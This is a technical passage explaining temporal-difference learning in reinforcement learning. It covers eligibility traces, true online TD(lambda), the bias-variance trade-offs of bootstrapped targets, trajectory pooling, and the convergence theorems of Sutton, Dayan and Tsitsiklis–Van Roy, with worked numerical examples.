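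Suppose a learner sees ten days that look identical, followed by rain. It forecasts a 0.5 probability of rain on each day, with λ = 1 and α = 0.2. Because the forecast stays the same, the first nine TD errors are zero, and by the tenth day the trace has grown to 10. The final TD error is 0.5, so the forecast moves by 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, from 0.5 to 1.5, which is not a valid probability. A supervised learner that adds up ten corrections and applies them all at once also ends at 1.5. If it instead applied them one at a time, each would close a fifth of the remaining gap to 1, and the forecast would end at about 0.946.

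*True online TD(λ)*, which van Seijen and Sutton introduced in 2014, avoids this problem. It starts from a forward view that can be used before the sequence ends. An averaged target normally depends on the outcome, but the learner can cut the average off at the latest forecast and give that forecast all the remaining weight. With λ = 0.5, and ignoring the effect of the updates on later forecasts, Monday's forecast would have a target of 0.75 on Tuesday, 0.675 on Wednesday, 0.75 on Thursday and 0.7625 on Friday. Each day the learner goes back to the weights it had at the start of the week and redoes every correction with the new targets.

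Done literally, this takes more work every day. van Seijen and colleagues show that for weighted sums a learner can get exactly the same weights by adding two terms to ordinary TD(λ). One is in the trace, which for a single final outcome becomes

e_t = λ e_{t−1} + x_t − αλ (e_{t−1} · x_t) x_t

The last term reduces the trace to the extent that today's observation resembles those already in it. In the ten-day example, the trace reaches about 4.46 instead of 10, and the forecast ends at 0.946. The other term corrects for how much the latest weight change moved the prediction for the current state.

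They compared the methods on randomly generated processes, on data from a prosthetic arm controlled by muscle signals, and on an Atari game. True online learning often learned faster than the ordinary version and never learned slower. It uses the same amount of memory but in some cases takes nearly twice the computing time.

### Traces for neural networks

The exact equivalence at every step depends on the predictions being weighted sums. According to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026), nobody has yet extended the true online methods to neural networks. The weaker result, that the totals are equal when the weights stay fixed, still holds for neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) proves it for three other rules designed for nonlinear predictions.

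For years, most researchers believed traces didn't work with neural networks. They used the forward view instead, storing stretches of experience and computing the averaged targets afterward. This has started to change. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes programs that use traces, store no past experience and often do about as well as programs that store it.

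The rules above use a single constant learning rate α, but people usually train neural networks with an optimizer such as Adam, which gives each weight its own learning rate and keeps adjusting it. Elelimy and White proved that a changing learning rate has to go inside the trace, so that each gradient is multiplied by the rate at the time it enters. The common shortcut of multiplying the whole trace by the current rate gives a different total whenever the rates change. Even for weighted sums, this can lead the learner to settle on different predictions.

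Adam can't be fixed by moving its learning rate into the trace, because it sets the rate for each correction partly by the size of that correction. In the forward view, the size of Monday's correction depends on everything up to Friday, so no trace built during the week can reproduce it exactly. Elelimy and White therefore designed FSD, an optimizer that sets the rates using only the gradients of the predictions, which are available immediately.

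They tested it on seven simulated robot-control tasks. FSD earned the highest return on six and tied with plain gradient descent on the seventh. On the humanoid task, neither plain gradient descent nor Adam with the shortcut learned anything. The study covered control problems with fairly small networks, and the researchers call it narrow, so it is weak evidence about how traces would perform in a large forecasting model.

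### Forecasting a fixed time ahead

A forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain in seven days can use TD learning only if they also make forecasts for one to six days ahead.

Write P_t^δ for the forecast made on day t of rain δ days later, with δ running from 1 to 7, and let P_t^0 be the actual weather on day t, coded as 1 or 0. Temporal consistency then links the forecasts for any one date:

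P_t^δ = E[ P_{t+1}^{δ−1} | s_t ]

Sutton gives each distance its own weights, w^δ. With λ = 0, the update is

Δw^δ = α (P_{t+1}^{δ−1} − P_t^δ) ∇P_t^δ

On Tuesday the learner corrects all seven of Monday's forecasts, but only the correction to the one-day forecast uses actual weather, namely whether it rained on Tuesday. Information from the weather reaches the one-day forecasts first, then passes from those to the two-day forecasts, and so on up to seven. With λ above 0, the information can spread faster, but the learner must then use each change in a forecast to correct only earlier forecasts of the same date.

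An outcome-based learner wouldn't need the extra forecasts, because it could wait a week to check each seven-day forecast. The number of extra forecasts that TD learning needs depends on the length of a step. Van Hasselt and Sutton use the example of predicting a stock index 30 days ahead. A learner that does this daily needs 30 forecasts at a time, and one that does it hourly needs 720. Predicting the index at the end of the year doesn't require extra forecasts.

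Sutton drew a general recipe from this case:

1. If the problem doesn't already supply a sequence of related predictions, embed it in a larger set of problems that does.
2. Write an equation for how predictions at successive times should be related.
3. Use the mismatch between the two sides of that equation to correct the earlier prediction.

He noted that people set up problems in much the same way in dynamic programming, a method for solving a problem by breaking it into successive stages.

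The equation in the second step sometimes includes a term besides the two predictions. For the remaining delay of a packet in a network, the earlier prediction should equal the time that has passed since it was made plus the new prediction. If the learner predicts 10 milliseconds and 3 milliseconds later predicts 9 more, the target is 12 and the error is +2.

The same method works for the question "Will the central bank cut rates within six months?", asked every month. The learner also needs forecasts for five months, four months and so on. If the bank cuts rates in the first month, the target for the six-month forecast is 1. If it doesn't, the target is the five-month forecast made next month, which has the same deadline. Using the six-month forecast made next month would give the bank an extra month to act, which would tend to make the earlier forecast too high.

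## Later predictions versus final outcomes as targets

Sutton used a board game to show how a later prediction can be a better target than the outcome. A player has reached a certain position many times and lost 90% of those games. In a new game, the player comes to a position they have never seen, moves from there to the familiar bad position, and happens to win.

An outcome-based learner has seen the new position once, in a game that was won, so its target is 1. A TD learner's target is 0.1, the value of the bad position that followed. The TD target is more accurate because the new position led to one that usually loses, and the win came from later luck unrelated to how good the new position was. If the player had lost, which was more likely, the outcome-based learner's target would have been 0, which is closer but still too low, because the bad position has a 10% chance of winning.

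Sutton then reversed the example. Suppose the bad position usually leads to defeat, but always leads to victory when it follows the new position. This can happen when the description of a position leaves something out. In chess, a player's right to castle depends on earlier moves, so you can't always determine it from the board alone. The right value for the new position is now 1. The outcome-based learner gets this from the first game, while the TD learner keeps moving its estimate toward a value near 0.1. Sutton considered this an odd case but accepted that misleading sequences are a bigger problem for TD methods than for supervised ones.

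### Noise in the outcome and error in the prediction

The *bias* of a target is the distance between its average and the right value, and its *variance* measures how much it scatters around that average. The target's average squared distance from the right value is the variance plus the square of the bias.

In the original example, the right value for the new position is 0.1. The outcome averages 0.1, so it has no bias, but its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The later prediction, which is the learner's estimate for the bad position, doesn't depend on the luck of the current game, so it has no variance as a target, but it may have a bias b. For a single game, the later prediction is the better target if b² is less than 0.09, which means the estimate must be below 0.4. A new learner that still gives every position a value of 0.5 would do better with the outcome.

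Outcomes become a better target as the number of games grows, because the average of N outcomes has a variance of 0.09/N, while averaging the same biased prediction N times doesn't reduce the bias. If the estimate for the bad position stayed five percentage points too high, outcomes would be the better target after 36 games. Normally it doesn't stay that high, because the learner also corrects it after every game that passes through the bad position.

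The new position always led to the same place. When several states can come next, the later prediction scatters too. If the process has the Markov property, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

Var(z | s_t) = Var( E[z | s_{t+1}] | s_t ) + E[ Var(z | s_{t+1}) | s_t ]

The first term is the variance of a correct next prediction. The second is the noise from everything that happens after that prediction, which a learner avoids by using the next prediction as its target. In the barometer example, the forecaster says 75% on Monday, so the outcome has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Tuesday's correct forecast will be 90% or 50%, with a variance of only 0.0375, so using it as the target instead of the outcome removes four-fifths of the noise.

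The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives an example in which the later prediction still contains some of the noise. A commuter leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes, gets stuck behind a slow truck, and takes 23. With a learning rate of 1/2, the Monte Carlo update adds 4 minutes to the prediction for leaving the highway. According to the chapter, this is probably too much, since the truck was likely bad luck. The TD update adds 2.5 minutes, because the commuter's next prediction, made behind the truck, raised the expected total trip time by 5 minutes. The TD update leaves out the later delays, but the truck had already affected the next prediction.

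### Sutton's random walks

To test whether later predictions make better targets, Sutton used a random walk, which is about the simplest process whose state changes over time. Five states, B to F, stand in a row between two end points, A and G. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. The outcome is 1 at G and 0 at A, and the learner keeps a separate prediction for each of the five states.

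The correct prediction for each state is the average of its two neighbors' values, with 0 at A and 1 at G. The values therefore rise in equal steps: 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and tried λ values of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. He measured the root mean squared difference between the learned predictions and the correct ones, averaged over the training sets.

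In one experiment, Sutton presented each set of ten walks repeatedly until the predictions stopped changing. Their error relative to the correct predictions was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. At λ = 1 the rule is the Widrow-Hoff rule, which under repeated presentation is known to minimize the error between the predictions and the outcomes in the training set. Sutton's explanation is that the correct predictions are the ones that do best on future walks, and these can differ from the predictions that best fit the ten training walks.

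Ten walks provide only ten outcomes, but a walk from D takes nine steps on average, so they include about ninety moves. Each move is evidence about where walks go next. At λ = 0, the learner estimates each state's value from the moves out of it. At λ = 1, it ignores the order of the states and uses only which states each walk visited and where it ended.

In the other experiment, Sutton presented each training set once, updated the weights after every walk, and started all predictions at 0.5. Again, λ = 1 gave the worst predictions at every learning rate he tried, but the best λ was now about 0.3 rather than 0.

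TD(0) does worse here because information travels back slowly. Suppose that early in training a walk goes from D to E to F and then ends at G, and the learning rate is 0.2. The predictions for D, E and F are all 0.5, so only the last TD error is nonzero. TD(0) raises F's prediction to 0.6 and doesn't change the other two. With λ = 0.3, E's prediction also rises to 0.53, and D's to 0.509. Presenting the same walks repeatedly removes TD(0)'s disadvantage, because each pass carries the change back one more state.

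Sutton suggested another remedy: processing each walk backward. The learner first moves F toward the outcome, then E toward F's new value, and so on, so a single pass carries the outcome all the way back. The learner must wait for the walk to end before learning from it, but Sutton expected this method to produce the best predictions when a learner trains on stored data.

Both experiments use the same tiny process, which fully satisfies the Markov property, and a learner that can represent the correct predictions exactly. They show that final outcomes can be a worse target than later predictions, but there is no reason to expect 0.3 to be the best setting elsewhere.

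### Two answers from eight sequences

A standard textbook example compares the two methods on the same data. A learner has seen eight sequences from an unknown process with two states, A and B. One sequence started in A, moved to B, and ended with outcome 0. The other seven started in B and ended immediately, six with outcome 1 and one with outcome 0.

Both methods give B the value 3/4, because six of the eight visits to B ended in 1. The Monte Carlo method averages the outcomes that followed A. The only one was 0, so it gives A the value 0. TD(0) keeps correcting A's prediction until it equals the prediction for the next state, which was always B, so it gives A the value 3/4. For λ between 0 and 1, repeated training gives A the value 3/4 × (1 − λ).

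The Monte Carlo answer fits the data better, with zero error on A, while TD(0)'s squared error is 0.5625. But if the process has the Markov property, A's chance of ending in 1 is the same as B's, and there are eight observations of B. If B's chance is 3/4, one in four sequences through A will end in 0, so the single failure isn't surprising. On the other hand, starting in A might ruin the chances of success at B, in which case the Monte Carlo answer could be right, and one sequence through A isn't enough to tell whether that happens.

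TD(0)'s answer in this example is an instance of Sutton's Theorem 3. Let n_ij be the number of times the data contain a move from state i to state j, and let d_i be the total number of visits to state i. With a separate prediction for each state, one pass of TD(0) through the data changes the prediction for state i by α times

Σ_j n_ij (P_j − P_i) = d_i ( Σ_j (n_ij / d_i) P_j − P_i )

where P_j is the outcome if the sequence ends at j. The right-hand side is zero only when P_i equals the average of the predictions that followed it in the data. TD(0) therefore settles on the predictions that would be temporally consistent if the true transition probabilities were the observed fractions, n_ij / d_i.

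Those fractions are the *maximum-likelihood* estimate of the process, the probabilities that make the observed data most likely. (If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its chance of heads is 0.7.) Under repeated presentation, linear TD(0) converges to the predictions that would be exactly right if this estimated process were the true one (Theorem 3). The theorem requires a small enough learning rate, weight updates only after each complete pass, and linearly independent observation vectors, which let the learner set each state's prediction separately. The result is also called the *certainty-equivalence estimate* because it treats the estimated process as certain.

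One could also estimate all the transition probabilities and solve for the predictions directly. With n states, that takes memory proportional to n² and computation that can grow as n³. TD(0) reaches the same answer while storing only n predictions, although it needs many passes through the data.

Sutton called these predictions optimal but warned that there are many kinds of optimality. Someone who knew in advance which processes were likely could do better by using Bayes's rule. Partial knowledge can also help. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) considers a program that chooses its own actions. If the program picks each of two actions with probability one half, one of them may by chance make up 70% of the choices in the data, and batch TD(0) learns as if 70% were the correct proportion. Reweighting the data to match the correct proportions gave a lower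 mean squared error than TD(0) on three tasks.

Theorem 3 concerns the final predictions after repeated training. It doesn't prove that TD(0) learns faster from a single pass, and Sutton didn't claim it did. He thought it helped explain his results, because a method moving toward better final predictions may well be more accurate after its first steps.

### Pooling data from different starting points

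*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) quantifies the advantage. In its main example, a seller tests 100 versions of a webpage, showing each visitor one at random. Some visitors click through to a checkout page, and a small fraction of those buy. The seller wants to know how likely a visitor to each version is to buy.

The Monte Carlo estimate for a version is the fraction of its visitors who bought. The TD estimate multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate among everyone who reached checkout, whichever version they saw.

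Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 5% of visitors click, and 10% of those who click buy. A typical version then has 50 clicks and 5 sales, and an estimate based on those 5 sales has a standard error of about 45% of the true value. The TD estimate uses the version's 50 clicks and all 5,000 visits to the checkout page. Its standard error is about 14%, so its mean squared error is about ten times smaller.

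Cheikhi and Russo call this trajectory pooling. An example in the textbook chapter suggests the same idea: a commuter moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place. Only the first stretch of the trip is new, so the old predictions for the highway and the roads after it remain useful. A Monte Carlo learner would evaluate the new starting point using only complete trips from the new office.

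To measure pooling, Cheikhi and Russo define C(s, s′) as the fraction of visits to state s′ that come after a visit to state s. For the checkout page and any one version, this is 1/100. For a version and itself, it is 1. They then average C(s, s′) over all the states that a sequence can visit from s onward, including s. Each state's weight is proportional to the expected number of visits to it, multiplied by the variance of its one-step target, R_{t+1} + V(S_{t+1}). The average is the *inverse trajectory pooling coefficient*, C(s), which is small when there is a lot of pooling. Their theorem states that, as the number of sequences grows,

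(mean squared error of TD at s) / (mean squared error of Monte Carlo at s) → C(s)

In the webpage example, uncertainty about who clicks has about 9.5% of the weight and uncertainty about who buys has the other 90.5%. The coefficient is therefore 0.095 × 1 + 0.905 × 0.01, or about 0.10, which matches the tenfold reduction.

The coefficient can't be greater than 1, so TD is never worse in the long run in the setting they study. That setting has a finite number of states, the Markov property, and a separate prediction for each state. (With function approximation, the predictions that TD settles on can themselves be wrong, as the next section explains.)

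In Sutton's random walk, the coefficient is 0.52 for B and F, 0.75 for C and E, and 1 for D. Every walk starts at D, so no walk reaches another state without first visiting D, and TD has no additional data for D's prediction. These figures assume a Monte Carlo method that counts each walk once per state. Sutton's λ = 1 rule counts the outcome again each time a walk returns to a state, so the figures don't apply directly to his results.

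Cheikhi and Russo also simulated a process arranged in layers of five states. Each sequence moves through the layers one at a time, with random transitions and rewards. With 2,000 sequences and a horizon of 120 steps, TD's mean squared error for the value of a starting state was about five times smaller than Monte Carlo's. One would expect roughly this ratio if, after a few layers, only about a fifth of the sequences passing through any state had begun in that starting state.

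### Estimating the difference between two states

In the same simulation, TD estimated the difference in value between two starting states with a mean squared error up to 100 times smaller. When sequences from two starting states reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both. Any error in that estimate cancels when one value is subtracted from the other, leaving only errors from before the paths meet.

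The *crossing time*, H(s, s′), is the expected number of steps before sequences from s and s′ have a visited state in common, if we pair up the sequences in the way that makes this happen soonest. They don't have to be in that state at the same moment. For a large number n of sequences, Cheikhi and Russo prove that TD's mean squared error for the difference is at most about

2 σ² H(s, s′) / (n p)

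where σ² is the largest one-step variance in the process and p is the probability that a sequence visits s or the probability that it visits s′, whichever is smaller. If no sequence can visit both states, the Monte Carlo error generally grows with the full length of the sequences. In the layered simulation, it rose in proportion to the horizon, while TD's error stayed flat.

This helps the seller choose between two versions. The TD estimates for both use the same purchase rate, so their ranking depends only on the click rates, even if the purchase rate is badly wrong.

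### Learning from new data

So far, the theory has dealt with a fixed set of data. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, studied a learner that keeps collecting new data. In each phase, it samples n new k-step sequences from every state, then replaces each state's value with the average reward over those k steps plus the average discounted value of the states the sequences reached.

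They start from an analysis that Kearns and Singh published in 2000, which explains the benefit of bootstrapping as a trade between bias and variance. It bounds the largest error at any state after each phase:

new error ≤ sampling error in the k rewards + γ^k × old error

With a larger k, the estimate includes more random rewards but retains less of the old error. Pan and Schölkopf point out that this trade-off can't be the whole explanation. If the learner starts with exactly the right values, there is no bias to reduce, and further updates can only add noise. The bound also leaves out randomness in the states the sequences reach.

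They proved that, after many phases, the variance of the TD values is no greater than that of a Monte Carlo estimate from n complete sequences, for any k. The variance is smaller when the n sequences reach different states whose values have largely independent errors, because averaging cancels some of those errors. If every sequence reaches the same state, the errors don't cancel, and TD can have the same variance as Monte Carlo.

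This differs from the webpage example, where everyone who clicks reaches the same checkout page and TD gains a lot, because the seller has 5,000 visits to that page but only 50 clicks from each version. Pan and Schölkopf's learner samples n sequences from every state, so it has no more data on a shared state than on the states that lead to it.

### Rare events

Outcomes are least informative when the event is rare. Suppose a disaster requires six failures in a row, and each has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of disaster is one in a million, so a learner that uses only final outcomes would need millions of sequences to see a few disasters. Another learner could estimate the failure rate at each stage from 1,000 observations, or 6,000 in all. Multiplying the six estimates gives the chance of disaster with a standard error of about 23% of the true value.

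Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, proved a more general result for least-squares TD, which solves for the consistent predictions directly instead of approaching them gradually. In their examples, a process moves between neighboring states in a row of n states and takes an extremely long time to escape from the middle. The amount of data Monte Carlo needs for a given relative accuracy grows exponentially with n, while the relative variance of least-squares TD grows no faster than n³. Although escape is rare, each step between neighbors is fairly common, so a modest amount of data is enough to estimate the individual steps.

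However, the data have to cover the intermediate stages. Cheng and Weare assume that sequences start in every state the process can occupy before it escapes. If all the records of the disaster process began at the first stage, only one in 100,000 would reach the sixth. The advantage also depends on predicting over short steps. If the learner follows each sequence to its end before using a target, the method becomes Monte Carlo.

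### How much the state should contain

The seller's TD estimate assumes that people at checkout are equally likely to buy whichever version brought them there. Suppose one version has a misleading button, so 10% of its visitors click but only 2% of those buy. Its true purchase rate is 0.2%, compared with 0.5% for the others. TD multiplies the 10% click rate by a pooled purchase rate of nearly 10% and gets about 1%, which makes the worst version look like the best. More visitors would reduce the noise in this estimate but not its bias. As in Sutton's reversed example, the prediction at the shared state is right on average but wrong for those who arrived by a particular route.

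A higher λ reduces the bias by giving some weight to the actual outcomes. With λ = 0.5, repeated training would produce an estimate of about 0.6% for the misleading version, which is still too high. The estimates for all the versions would also be noisier.

The seller can remove the bias by including the version in the state, so that "checkout from version 7" and "checkout from version 8" are separate states. But then the purchase rate at each checkout state comes only from that version's own visitors, and the TD estimate is

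(clicks / visitors) × (sales / clicks) = sales / visitors

which is the Monte Carlo estimate. Adding the missing information has removed the pooling along with the bias.

Cheikhi and Russo showed the same loss with a process in which several starting states lead along separate paths that eventually meet. Sequences lasted 20 steps, and the researchers varied the step at which the paths met. TD's advantage shrank as the meeting point moved later. When the paths met only at the end, the two methods gave identical estimates.

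Using the entire history as the state guarantees the Markov property, but two sequences that have differed at any point can then never share a state again. Each state can therefore be reached by only one route. Every visit to a later state comes after a visit to each earlier state on that route, so C(s, s′) is 1 for every such pair and TD has no extra data to use.

A good state therefore leaves out details of the past that don't affect the outcome and keeps those that do. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a program should learn such states from data. With function approximation, histories can share data without being identical, because correcting one prediction also changes the predictions for similar inputs. How much they share depends on which histories the program treats as similar. This question comes up again later for language models, which read the whole text so far.

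## When learning from later predictions converges

A learner that trains on outcomes has a fixed standard to correct it, because Saturday's weather doesn't depend on the forecasts. A TD learner trains mostly on its own predictions, so a mistake in one prediction could spread to others and come back larger. In 1988, Sutton wrote that nobody had yet proved any TD method stable or convergent. (Ian Witten had sketched a proof for a related method in 1977, but it left out many steps, and Sutton thought the theorem was false.)

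### How an outcome reaches the earlier predictions

Suppose a learner predicts whether bills in a state legislature will become law. A bill in committee goes to the floor half the time and otherwise dies. On the floor, 60% of bills pass and go to the governor, 20% go back to committee, and 20% fail. The governor signs 90% of the bills that arrive. The correct predictions are 0.9 for a bill with the governor, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for one on the floor, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for one in committee.

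The learner starts with 0.5 for all three states. In each round, it replaces every prediction with the average of what can follow, which is the step P_{i+1} = Q P_i + R from earlier:

| Round | Committee | Floor | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.295 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.599 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.2995 | 0.598 | 0.9 |

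The governor's state is next to the outcome, so its prediction is correct after one round. The floor's prediction is nearly correct one round later, and the committee's one round after that. In round 2, the committee's prediction gets worse because it depends on the floor's earlier value of 0.4.

Setbacks like this can't accumulate. After n rounds, the error in a state's prediction is the average starting error of the states that bills from there reach in n steps, counting bills already decided as zero. Only one committee bill in ten goes to the floor and back (0.5 × 0.2), so from round 1 on, the committee's error falls to a tenth of its size every two rounds.

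Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, give a general version for targets that look n steps ahead:

largest new error ≤ γ^n × (largest chance of still running after n steps) × largest old error

Errors therefore shrink because of discounting, because sequences end, or both. Without discounting, one round of updates may not reduce the largest error. In the Saturday example, a sequence that starts on Monday takes at least five steps to end, so one round can pass the full error in Tuesday's forecast back to Monday's.

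### Sutton's Theorem 2

A real learner isn't given these percentages and sees one bill at a time. Theorem 2 covers TD(0) with weights updated after each sequence. The process must have the Markov property, have a finite number of states, and be certain to end eventually. The observation vectors must be linearly independent, as they are when a table stores one number per state. Under these conditions, the expected values of the predictions converge to the correct predictions from any starting weights, as long as the learning rate is constant and below some threshold.

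The proof follows the average change in the predictions. Let d_i be the average number of times a sequence visits state i. If all bills start in committee, the average bill visits committee 10/9 times, because some bills return, the floor 5/9 times, and the governor 1/3 of a time. With one number per state, the average change in the prediction for state i after one sequence is

α d_i × (average of what follows state i − P_i)

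Let y be the list of errors, each one a prediction minus its correct value. Each correct value equals the average of what follows it, so the correct values cancel out of this formula. On average, the errors change by −α D(I − Q)y, where D is a table with the visit counts d_i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the same kind of table with ones on the diagonal.

Sutton showed that D(I − Q) is *positive definite*, which means that yᵀD(I − Q)y is above zero for every list of errors that aren't all zero. The average correction then always points at least partly toward the correct predictions, and a small enough step reduces the sum of the squared errors. (The same argument works for the weights when the observation vectors are not a simple table.)

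Sutton used a lemma about matrices with large diagonal entries, but the result is easier to see if we rearrange the expression into squares:

2 yᵀD(I − Q)y = Σ_i (u_i + d_i e_i) y_i² + Σ_i Σ_j d_i q_ij (y_i − y_j)²

Here u_i is the chance that a sequence starts in state i, e_i is the chance that it ends on the next step from i, and q_ij is the chance that it moves from i to j. No term can be negative, so the total can be zero only if the error is zero in every starting state and equal at both ends of every possible move, which makes the error zero everywhere.

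The rearrangement relies on one fact about the visit counts:

d_j = u_j + Σ_i d_i q_ij

A sequence visits a state either by starting there or by arriving from another state, so the floor's count is 0 + 10/9 × 0.5 = 5/9. Counts produced by the process always satisfy this equation, but arbitrary counts usually don't. Training on states as often as the process visits them is called *on-policy weighting*. A learner that stores one number per state doesn't need this weighting, as long as it keeps updating every state. When states share parameters, other weightings can make the predictions diverge, as the next section explains.

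### Convergence of the predictions themselves

Theorem 2 concerns averages over many possible histories of training. Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *TD(λ) Converges with Probability 1*, call this a very weak criterion. A program that answers 0 or 1 at random has an expected answer of 0.5 from the start, but its answers never settle.

With a constant learning rate, TD predictions also keep moving, though usually less. Each time a bill reaches the governor, the learner moves its prediction for that state toward 1 or 0. With α = 0.1, the prediction eventually varies around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, compared with about two points when α = 0.01.

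To settle completely, the learner has to reduce its learning rate over time. The usual conditions are that the learning rates α_1, α_2, … have an infinite sum and their squares a finite sum. The first condition lets the learner correct a starting error of any size, and the second limits the total effect of noise. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both. The sequence 1, 1/4, 1/9, … shrinks too fast, so the learner can stall before it has corrected its starting error.

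Sutton had conjectured that his theorem also held for λ between 0 and 1, and Peter Dayan proved this in 1992. Dayan and Sejnowski then proved that the predictions themselves converge to the correct values with probability 1 for any λ, if the observation vectors are linearly independent. Their version of the rule uses decreasing learning rates and moves predictions back into a fixed, wide range if they leave it.

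Jaakkola and colleagues gave a different proof, based on the theory of noisy averaging, that predictions stored in a table converge with probability 1. Their theorem covers updates after every step or after every sequence, and each state can have its own learning rate. It requires γλ < 1. For predictions of a single event without discounting (γ = 1), this excludes only λ = 1, where the learner trains on outcomes and the theory of supervised learning applies.

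### Fewer parameters than states

A forecaster that reads text or looks at weather maps can't keep a separate number for every state. Suppose the bill learner has one number for all bills in committee or on the floor, and another for bills with the governor. It then can't predict 0.3 for bills in committee and 0.6 for bills on the floor.

The best representable predictions are the *projection* of the correct ones, meaning those closest to them in squared error, with each state weighted by how often the process visits it. Bills visit committee twice as often as the floor, so the projection is (2 × 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4. A Monte Carlo learner also ends at 0.4, because that is the average outcome over all visits to the two states.

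A TD(0) learner ends somewhere else. Let w be the shared prediction, and suppose the governor's prediction is already 0.9. The average target is 0.5w for a bill in committee and 0.54 + 0.2w for one on the floor. Since one number has to serve both states, the average update moves w toward the weighted average of these targets:

(2 × 0.5w + 0.54 + 0.2w) / 3 = 0.18 + 0.4w

If w starts at 0.5 and each update moves it all the way to this average, its next values are 0.38, 0.332 and 0.3128. These values approach 0.3, the fixed point, which the learning rule leaves unchanged on average.

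In general, let T be the operation that replaces each prediction with the average of what follows (including any reward), and let Π be the projection. Temporal consistency requires V = TV, which is known in reinforcement learning as the Bellman equation. With shared parameters, no representable V may satisfy it, so TD(0) instead solves the *projected Bellman equation*

V = ΠTV

The TD answer of 0.3 is right for committee but 0.3 too low for the floor. The Monte Carlo answer of 0.4 is 0.1 too high for committee and 0.2 too low for the floor. Weighted by visits, the root mean squared error is about 0.17 for TD and 0.14 for Monte Carlo, and more data won't remove the difference. When a bill reaches the floor, its chance doubles, but the learner's prediction stays the same. This makes the targets for committee too low, which lowers the shared prediction.

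TD's forecast for bills in committee is right because every bill starts there. The TD errors in one sequence add up to z − P_1, the error of the first forecast. If the learner can raise all its predictions by the same amount, these sums average zero at the fixed point of TD(0), so first forecasts are right on average. The Monte Carlo learner, by contrast, gives new bills a 40% chance, although only 30% become law. Someone who cares mainly about early forecasts might prefer the TD answer here, despite its larger overall error.

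### Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD(λ) converges with probability 1 for every λ from 0 to 1 when predictions are linear and have fewer parameters than states. They assume that γ is below 1 and that the process runs forever and can get from any state to any other. The features must be linearly independent, so that no weight is redundant, and the learning rates must satisfy the two conditions above. The learner must also train on states in the order in which the process visits them. For infinitely many states, they add conditions on how quickly the process settles into its long-run behavior. For each λ, the limit is the only solution of the projected equation for that λ.

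In the proof, the distance between two sets of predictions is their root mean squared difference, weighted by how often the process visits each state in the long run. Applying T to both sets replaces their difference at each state with γ times the average difference at the next states. Averaging doesn't increase the distance, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, and because the process visits the next states with the same long-run frequencies as the present ones, so the weights stay the same. T therefore reduces the distance to at most γ times what it was.

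Projection can't increase the distance either, just as the shadows two points cast straight down onto a floor can't be farther apart than the points. Applying T and then Π therefore shrinks the distance between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times what it was. This means ΠT has only one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly leads there. TD takes small, noisy steps whose average direction leads there too.

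This argument holds only if both operations use the same weighting. If the learner trains on states at frequencies that differ from that weighting, its projection uses different weights and may increase distances in the original measure by more than γ reduces them.

For λ above 0, the reduction factor is γ(1 − λ)/(1 − λγ). With γ = 0.9, it is 0.9 at λ = 0, about 0.82 at λ = 0.5, and 0 at λ = 1. At λ = 1, the average update is ordinary gradient descent on the distance from the correct predictions. When λ is below 1, each update reduces the distance to a target computed from the current predictions, and the target then changes. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out that these updates aren't true gradient descent, so they needed a different kind of proof.

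They also assume that the process stays the same during training. Their theorem doesn't cover a program that uses its predictions to choose actions, unless the program eventually settles on one way of acting.

### How accurate the limit is

In a shorter account of this work, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, give the bound

error of the TD(λ) limit ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest achievable error

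where both errors are weighted root mean squared errors, and the smallest achievable error is that of the projection. The case λ = 0 takes only two steps. The TD limit's error is at most the projection's error plus the distance between the TD limit and the projection. That distance is at most γ times the TD limit's error, because ΠT maps the TD limit to itself and the correct predictions to the projection. Hence error ≤ best + γ × error, and so error ≤ best/(1 − γ).

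A footnote to the 1997 paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter bound. The projection's error and the step from the projection to the TD limit are at right angles, so their squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. At λ = 0, this gives error² ≤ best² + γ² × error², and the factor falls to 1/√(1 − γ²). The two bounds compare as follows for γ = 0.9:

| λ | Original factor | Tighter factor |
|---|---|---|
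| 0 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the best achievable error were two percentage points, the error at TD(0)'s limit would be at most 20 points under the first bound and at most 4.6 under the second.

These are worst cases, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy thought they strongly suggested that a higher λ gives a more accurate limit. They also acknowledged experiments, including Sutton's, in which learning was faster with a λ below 1. The two findings are compatible because each state in Sutton's random walk had its own prediction, so the smallest achievable error was zero and every λ had the same correct limit. There, λ could change only how fast the predictions were learned and how much noise in the data affected them. When states share parameters, a low λ can still reduce noise, but it may also make the limit less accurate.

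### Forecasting one event without discounting

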